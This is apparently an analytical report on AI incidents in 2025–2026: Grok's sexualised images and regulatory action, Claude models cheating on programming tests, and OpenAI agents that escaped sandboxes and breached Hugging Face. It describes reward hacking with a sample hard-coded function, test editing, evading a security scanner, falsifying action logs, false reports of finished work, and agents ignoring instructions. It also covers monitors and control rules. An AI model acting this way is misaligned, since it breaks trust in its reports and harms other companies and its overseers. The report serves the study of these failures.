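Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation covers, among other questions, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

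X had already filed three annual risk reports under that law. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

The formal investigations have been slow to produce results. As of its October 14, 2026 update, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not issued even a provisional view, and the Commission's investigation was still open in December. Ofcom did obtain some changes by negotiation. In January xAI restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom had no power to investigate because of a gap in the law. xAI later blocked pornographic image generation on that service for people with UK internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit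 conversations with UK users. Those later changes depend on the user's location, so they may not protect people in other countries.

In the United States, California opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Virginia also alleges that xAI sent a national clearing house more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation in the last four months of 2025, and that more than 90% of them were at first unusable to police because xAI had withheld basic user and location data. No court has ruled on these claims. In July, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law that penalises companies whose AI tools make such images. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

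### What xAI's model cards measure

xAI has run one test across several models, so its cards allow a limited comparison. The test consists of several thousand requests that break xAI's rules, and the score is the share that the model answers. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the rate was 0.00. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it was 0.07 with reasoning and 0.05 without. The newer model was therefore somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests, although differences in setup could explain part of the rise.

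The Grok 4.1 card, published about five weeks before users began posting large numbers of Grok's images on X, also lists filters for child sexual abuse material. The refusal test measures the underlying language model, so a good score is weak evidence of how an image tool will behave. xAI nonetheless reused the test in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), three months after the image incident.

xAI has not run other tests consistently. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) states that xAI did not test the coding model, released in August 2025, for political bias, persuasion or sycophancy. The model gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on a test called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI had set itself a limit of 50% only a week earlier. The card says xAI did not consider the result a serious concern because it did not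 expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. That may be reasonable, but a limit is of little use if the developer can waive it at the first release.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on child safety, sycophancy and "epistemic bias", the last of which is probably the closest to the political failures of 2025. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still has sections on child safety and sycophancy, but its chapter on the model's behaviour no longer has one on epistemic bias.

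## Claude models that cheat on programming tests, 2025 to 2026

xAI changed its published tests from one model card to the next, so outsiders could rarely tell whether Grok had improved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured one failure in model after model since 2025. Some Claude models cheat on programming tests, which means that they write code that passes the tests they can see without solving the underlying problem. This is a form of reward hacking. It is a recurring tendency and not a single incident, but a user who trusts the passing tests may put broken code into service.

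Suppose a programmer wants a function that gives the number of days in any month, and supplies tests for January 2025, April 2025 and February 2024. A cheating model could write this:

```python
def days_in_month(month, year):
    if (month, year) == (4, 2025):
        return 30
    if (month, year) == (2, 2024):
        return 29
    return 31
```

All three tests pass, but the function also gives June 31 days.

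### What Anthropic knew about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model occasionally cheated on programming tests in tools like Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs tests by itself. Usually the model wrote the expected answers straight into the code. Sometimes it changed the tests to match its faulty output. It tended to try honest solutions first and cheat after several failed, for example because two tests contradicted each other.

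Anthropic traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning, during which the model had found that it could earn rewards by cheating. People who tried the model before release had not noticed, because the cheating was rare in normal use and mostly appeared late in long programming sessions. Automated classifiers found it in transcripts from training. Anthropic ran similar classifiers on 9,833 varied conversations and found no reward hacking, so a broad sample of ordinary use would have missed the problem.

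Reading the model's written reasoning would not have reliably caught the cheating either. Anthropic's researchers gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a planted clue, and looked at cases where the clue had changed its answer. In both sets, when the clue was grading code that contained the answer, the model's reasoning never acknowledged using it.

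Anthropic made partial fixes before launch and said they had significantly reduced the cheating in typical use, but it gave no rate. It advised customers to watch for unexpected changes to test files and to tell the model to write general solutions. Anthropic released the model knowing it still had this fault, and said it would keep working on it in future versions.

### How Anthropic turned the failure into a test

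For its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic built tests from the failure and ran them throughout training. They come close to the regression tests that the incident cycle calls for. There were three kinds:

- **Hack-prone tasks** are hard programming problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated, although an honest solution exists. A classifier reads each answer and looks for cheating. Separately, Anthropic runs the code on hidden tests that the model never saw, which code written only for the visible tests should fail.
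- **Impossible tasks** have no honest solution, because of a faulty test or a missing piece of software, for example. The model can either admit defeat or cheat. Anthropic runs them once with minimal instructions and once with an added instruction to write a general solution, avoid hard-coding the tests and report anything wrong with the task.
- **Training tasks** come from the practice problems used in reinforcement learning, and a classifier measures how often the model cheats on them.

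Like OpenAI's mental health tests, the hack-prone tasks make later models look somewhat better than they are, because Anthropic chose problems that an earlier model had handled badly. The hidden tests can also count an unintentional bug as cheating. The impossible tasks avoid both problems, but Anthropic designed them to provoke cheating, so models cheat on them much more often than a user should expect in ordinary work.

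### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic attributes the improvement in Claude 4 to changes in how it trained and monitored the models. It fixed training tasks that a model could pass by cheating and made the reward signal harder to exploit. It also rewrote the instructions in the training tasks to better match the behavior that was rewarded, because a model that is told to write a general solution but is rewarded for passing the tests by any means learns that it can ignore the instruction.

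Anthropic also improved its classifiers to catch ways of gaming a task beyond those it had seen in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It trained human reviewers to recognise reward hacks and set up a programme for them to respond quickly.

Most of these remedies are changes to the training data and reward signals, so a team that reuses the repaired tasks and the monitors benefits again. Anthropic made the changes together, so readers can't tell from the falling rates how much each one contributed.

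### The first results

The table gives the share of cases in which each model cheated. The figures come from the Claude 4 card and Anthropic's August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, which reports results from the same tests.

| Model | Hack-prone tasks, classifier | Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with instruction | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
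| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 52% | 18% | 10% |

Both Claude 4 models cheated far less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and responded much better to the instruction. The instruction had no useful effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's February advice to customers, at least for tasks that a model can't solve honestly.

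Anthropic gives an example in which models had to write a function to calculate integrals, and one of the four tests expected a wrong value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expected answers to all four tests into its code. When told not to do this, it still hard-coded the answer to the faulty test and announced that all tests had passed. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4 added a special case for the faulty test and admitted it in a note at the end. With the instruction, it left the correct solution alone and told the user that the test was wrong.

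Opus 4 could still cheat in elaborate ways. In one example, it wrote code that checked which test was calling it and produced the expected error only for that test.

Anthropic initially mismeasured the effect of the instruction. It first reported that, with the instruction, Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10%. The corrected figures are 19% and 7%, which reverses the order of the two models. The corrected card still has a caption describing a more than ninefold reduction in Opus 4's rate from the instruction, but the reduction is less than threefold under the new figures. Anthropic found and disclosed the error itself, though outsiders without access to the test could hardly have found it.

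Opus 4.1 cheated at the same average rate as Opus 4, though slightly more often on some tests. Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

### Harder tests and the 4.5 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, uses revised tests. Anthropic added hack-prone problems on which the Claude 4 models had cheated, and fixed bugs that had slightly raised the hidden-test rates. It kept the impossible tasks but moved them out of Claude Code into simpler software. Because of these changes, the figures below can't be compared with those in the first table, but Anthropic reran the older models, so readers can compare models within the new table. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, which repeats the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 figures.

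| Model | Hack-prone tasks, classifier | Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with instruction | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 41% | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 5% | 70% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% | 2% |
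| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 35% | 1% |

On the hack-prone tasks, the cheating seen in February 2025 had almost disappeared by November. The rate measured by hidden tests, which don't depend on a classifier's judgement, also fell to zero. If the models had merely learned to cheat in ways the classifier missed, their code should still have failed those tests. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5 to further repairs to its practice tasks and reward signals, and to monitoring that let the company respond quickly when a new kind of cheating appeared.

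Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did much worse on the impossible tasks, still cheating on more than half of them without the instruction. One likely reason is that the hack-prone problems come from the same pool as Anthropic's training tasks, where it has concentrated its fixes. Another difference is that the only honest response to an impossible task is to give up, which a model rewarded only for finished work has little reason to learn.

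The revision left the overall picture the same but changed some comparisons between models a good deal, although Anthropic told readers that the comparisons had not changed. In the first version, Opus 4 cheated on far fewer impossible tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while in the revised version both cheated on 85%. With the instruction, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were almost level in the first version, but Opus 4.1 was 15 points worse in the revised one. Anthropic explains that parts of Claude Code had discouraged cheating, so some of the improvement in Opus 4 seems to have depended on that software.

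Opus 4.5 was also harder to correct than Sonnet 4.5. The two cheated about equally often on the impossible tasks without the instruction, but with it Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% and Sonnet 4.5 on 20%. The rates on the revised impossible tasks are all close to multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were about 40 problems. If each model tried each problem once, the difference is six problems, and chance could explain some of it.

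### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It covers impossible programming tasks and a newer test in which the model is given impossible tasks in ordinary computer programs that it operates through the screen.

| Model | Impossible programming tasks | With instruction | Impossible computer-use tasks | With instruction |
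|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

These figures also fit a set of 40 programming problems, so the test may be the same one that Anthropic used in 2025, but that is a guess. According to the summary, Mythos Preview had a lower rate on the programming tasks than all previous models, although Haiku 4.5 had scored 30% without the instruction. Either Anthropic changed the test again or it left its small models out of the claim. The safest comparison is between the two models in the table, where Mythos Preview did better on every measure.

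If the programming figures are comparable with the earlier ones, cheating by models that were not told to avoid it has fallen fairly steadily since Claude 4. When models were explicitly told not to cheat, the rate on the revised test went from 28% for Sonnet 4 to 20% for Sonnet 4.5, then rose to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and returned to 20% for Mythos Preview. On computer-use tasks, the instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse. This may be the more important failure for users, because the models cheated despite an explicit instruction not to.

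### Stopping learned cheating from spreading

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't easily prevent every reward hack in training, so in 2025 it also studied "natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking". In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour in training and then starts to misbehave in other ways. For example, a model rewarded for breaking a programmer's rules might become more likely to break rules in general.

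Anthropic's countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which adds text to some practice tasks saying that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The text is meant to keep the model from learning to disobey, and it would be counterproductive if the only aim were to reduce cheating on those tasks. A model with permission to take a shortcut isn't disobeying when it takes one, so rewarding the shortcut shouldn't teach it to disobey. Anthropic has used the technique since it trained the Claude 4 models, on a significant share of its programming tasks, including those most open to cheating. It leaves the added text out when it tests the models for cheating.

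Anthropic says inoculation prompting is effective at avoiding bad side effects. The rates in the tables can't confirm this, because they measure cheating on code and the method is meant to protect the model's behaviour elsewhere. The broader behavioural tests can't confirm it either. In simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's overall score for misaligned behaviour was less than half Sonnet 4's. But Anthropic trained both models with inoculation prompting, so its use alone doesn't explain the difference.

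The added text may have effects of its own. Anthropic examined patterns of activity inside Opus 4.5 and found that one inoculation prompt, which encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria, very often activated a pattern that researchers had labelled goal-directed AI behaviour. The label is only an interpretation, and Anthropic did not report any harm from the prompt, but teams that reuse these prompts would be wise to keep checking for such effects.

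### How well the lesson carried over

Claude's record is stronger evidence that lessons carry over to later models than OpenAI's results on sycophancy, because it covers more releases and because Anthropic retested older models when it changed the tests. The rate of cheating on hack-prone tasks fell from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4, stalled at Opus 4.1, and then fell to almost zero. This pattern would be hard to explain if Anthropic had started afresh with each model.

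It is less clear how many of these releases were new model generations. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on internet data up to July 2025, two months after Claude 4 came out, so at least some of its training was newer. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the same May 2025 data cutoff as the Opus 4.5 card. Opus 4.6 could be Opus 4.5 with more training, in which case it started with any fixes already in Opus 4.5's weights. The cutoff date alone doesn't prove this, but outsiders can't safely count every new model name as another successful transfer.

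All the measurements of cheating also came from Anthropic, which chose the problems, built the classifiers and decided when to revise the tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute had eight days to test an early version of Opus 4.5, but focused on whether the model would sabotage safety research. An independent group could find out more by testing every Claude model still available on a private set of impossible tasks.

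Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model behaved worse, but even its worst results were better than those of earlier models. This is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 generally improved, but the experiment concerned the alignment tests and does not show whether the model also recognised the programming tests.

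### Cheating that the tests miss

Most of these tests look for fairly blatant cheating, such as an expected answer written into the code. As that became rarer, subtler habits remained. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote tests that checked a stand-in instead of the real program, or worked around a bug instead of fixing it. The model could also be too confident in its own code. User reports gave Anthropic no reason to think this was worse than in earlier models, but Anthropic had no reliable test for it.

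Later, while training Opus 4.5, Anthropic saw the model declare a programming task finished because some of the tests had passed, and claim to have used tools it had never called. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview invented input data and cited sources it had not consulted. A user would find these problems harder to spot than a hard-coded answer, and a hidden test for the code would catch only some of them.

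Anthropic's detectors also miss cases outside programming. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its software for detecting cheating on two tests of research and general knowledge. The new detectors found three more cases of cheating on one test and up to eleven questionable solutions in one run of the other. The corrections lowered the model's scores by less than half a percentage point, but they show that a low measured rate of cheating depends partly on the detector.

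Opus 4.6 also sometimes took risky actions in programming and computer-use tasks without first asking the user's permission. A count of hard-coded answers would not reveal this fault, because a model can solve a problem honestly and still take unauthorised actions. Anthropic judged that the fault was not serious enough to affect the release.

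## OpenAI's agents and the breaches of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes acted without the user's permission, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models did so on a far larger scale. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves), hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

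The breach happened during testing, and OpenAI says it never planned to release the main model involved. The breach still counts as an incident because it harmed another company. OpenAI had seen smaller versions of the same behaviour in the months before.

### Events from October 2025 to September 2026

Most of the dates from May to August come from two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026: a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer technical report. The entries for October and April come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

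- **October 2025:** A model under test uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site so that it could cite the file in its answer.
- **April 2026:** Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared a workbook over the public internet.
- **May 12:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied them with software.
- **May 26:** Agents used that server to reach the internet.
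- **June 26:** Agents gained administrator control of the server. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its evaluations.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue.
- **July 5 to 7:** OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
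- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19 to 21:** OpenAI detected the activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed it.
- **August:** OpenAI said it had paused some of its training, and later published its findings.
- **September 3:** OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.
- **September 16:** OpenAI disclosed six more incidents.
- **September 20:** An agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI paused more of its work.
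- **September 28:** News broke that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A lesson that stayed with one model

OpenAI largely followed the recommended incident cycle in handling one early failure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where it ran, and then posted publicly.

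OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little damage, but it shows that shutting down a model does not undo what it has published.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and stated in its reasoning that it wanted to get past the scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal use, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session, since each step may look harmless by itself.

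Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gave no counts, and its severity judgment seems too lenient. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

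These tests resemble the regression tests described earlier, and OpenAI found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. OpenAI restored access several weeks before it published the account on July 20, so it probably had the new safeguards before the Hugging Face breach. But it had built those safeguards for one model's internal use, and the hacking tests that led to the breach ran without comparable monitoring. On the day the account appeared, OpenAI's security staff were finding evidence that other agents had attacked Hugging Face.

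### What OpenAI knew before July

More warnings came from training. The agent left the note on May 12 because it needed a missing file that another agent might have. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as an improvised message board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

The alert on June 27 was a better opportunity. In its technical report, OpenAI says that responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later, the agents had overloaded the server until it went down. This time responders discovered that agents had administrator control, revoked their credentials, and blocked the route they had used.

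The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff had identified it on June 27. They treated the event mainly as a security flaw to repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the technical report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The failure to act is more serious, since better detection would not have helped on June 27.

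The delay also affected what the model learned. OpenAI trained the internal model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared information with one another in more serious ways. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training made it more likely.

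OpenAI had fixed the test environment and erased the messages by rebuilding the server, but it had not changed the model's weights, so the model still tended to behave the same way. By the end of July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents had found another route to the internet and another way to leave messages.

Warnings also came from outside OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In June, METR reported on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not described any change to the July hacking tests in response to either report.

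### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

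Only a small share of all the agents took part in the attack, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined quickly.

The agents got in using login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

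Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, eleven days after the agents got back online. Later that day, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents running on a different internal model also regained control of the software server, using access keys that earlier agents had left behind. This model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later-stage training, so the behavior was not confined to one unusual model.

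OpenAI's description of the main model has changed. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called the model "pre-release". In August OpenAI said the model was for internal research only and not intended for release. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the model had indirectly influenced later products, for example by generating their training data.

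### Why the agents attacked

Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble, as they did in Anthropic's tests for cheating. OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that the share of impossible tasks is higher, at roughly 30% to 40%. They call a task impossible if nobody can attack the program through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by obtaining the flag another way. Some of the successes OpenAI recorded before July may therefore have been cheating too.

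Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary cause of the incident, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. The agents had read ExploitGym's paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

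OpenAI acknowledges that it had not included that check. The agents could therefore have submitted their flags days earlier. Both accounts describe reward hacking but imply different remedies. Teaching models to report an impossible task and stop would be a better remedy than hiding the answers more carefully, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The agents also influenced one another. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents and believes this training led to the improvised communication.

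Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful examples in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring, but incident investigators rely on the same records.

### The limits of the outside investigation

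Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of their evidence came from July 7 onward. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded several subjects:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
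- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs worked
- the later attack on OpenAI's own systems

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of these subjects, which matter most for the next model. The investigators also could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

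The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The reported number of agents involved is probably about right, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts. The account of motives is less certain because it depends more on the model's interpretation.

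### Whether monitoring would have caught it

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. OpenAI used software to check these chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour in many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the July hacking tests. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running.

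This claim concerns the system OpenAI was running in late August, after it had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. It does not show what the monitors of early July would have done. A monitor tuned on an incident should be good at recognising that incident, so a fairer test would use a breach that OpenAI had not used to improve the system. OpenAI also did not say how many false alarms the improved system raises.

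Even so, the claim is believable. The agents discussed their plans openly, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. If the breach began early on July 11, when agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face, the alert would have come by early July 10. By then the agents might have been online for two days, but OpenAI could still have stopped them.

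OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change may be as important as the monitoring itself, because alerts help only if someone acts on them, and staff no longer need proof of danger to justify stopping a test.

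OpenAI also ran the hacking tests without protections it had for customers. In later experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Such protections do not prevent all harm in ordinary use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, reports that the released GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. OpenAI had already warned of such risks.

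### The pauses and the repairs

OpenAI shut down the workloads using the internal model's family by July 23, then found and stopped one more version on July 29. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main model, much like the cautious developer in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the company's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. The pauses delayed the company's research at considerable cost, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise would be.

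As part of its repairs, OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. These rules apply automatically to new models, so they should outlast any single model.

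Changes to training are harder to carry over. OpenAI is expanding the graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It says it is already using many of these methods in its next generation of models. It plans to act during a training run if misbehaviour exceeds set limits, which it has not published. Such limits might have caught the problem as it grew in May and June.

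OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff during the same weeks. By mid-August it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another automated summary. Those groups may do the work equally well, but a warning had just failed to pass from one OpenAI team to another, and a reorganisation can create more gaps like that.

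### GPT-6 Astra and the release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, eight days after it published its findings on the breach. It had added alignment tests for Astra in response to the incident.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour is less encouraging. In August OpenAI noticed that an unreleased Astra model had been writing improper instructions to itself in the summaries of earlier work that it writes and later reads during long tasks. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. The UK AI Security Institute also found that, in simulations, a pre-release Astra with its cyber safeguards off attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

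Astra may also be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI's claim about catching the July breach depends on the agents having written down what they were doing. If newer models write down less, the same monitor will catch less, even if OpenAI runs it everywhere.

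On September 20 an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other tool use by its most capable models, including in training and evaluation. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

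The September event partly repeats the July one, since an agent again got past a control on internet access. OpenAI responded much better this time, stopping the run before any known harm to another company and reporting the event within days.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI learned from the breach. It had released both the April 2025 GPT-4o update and GPT-5.1 Instant despite warning signs, but this time it held a model back because of a fault closely related to the one behind the July attack.

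The decision shows that OpenAI's tests and its willingness to act on them have improved. It also shows that the changes to training had not yet removed the tendency from a newer model. OpenAI has not published the results that led to the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the tests that caught the fault came from the July incident.

### How OpenAI now discloses incidents

OpenAI began writing disclosure rules after outsiders found an incident it had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had been using the site in the spring. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew about the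 episode but did not disclose it because the company did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour.

The framework OpenAI published on September 16 has a wider scope. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains that it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to deployment. It includes events that caused no harm, such as near misses.

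Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, first reported the process, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relays the details. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
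| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed deadline, especially if other organisations are involved |

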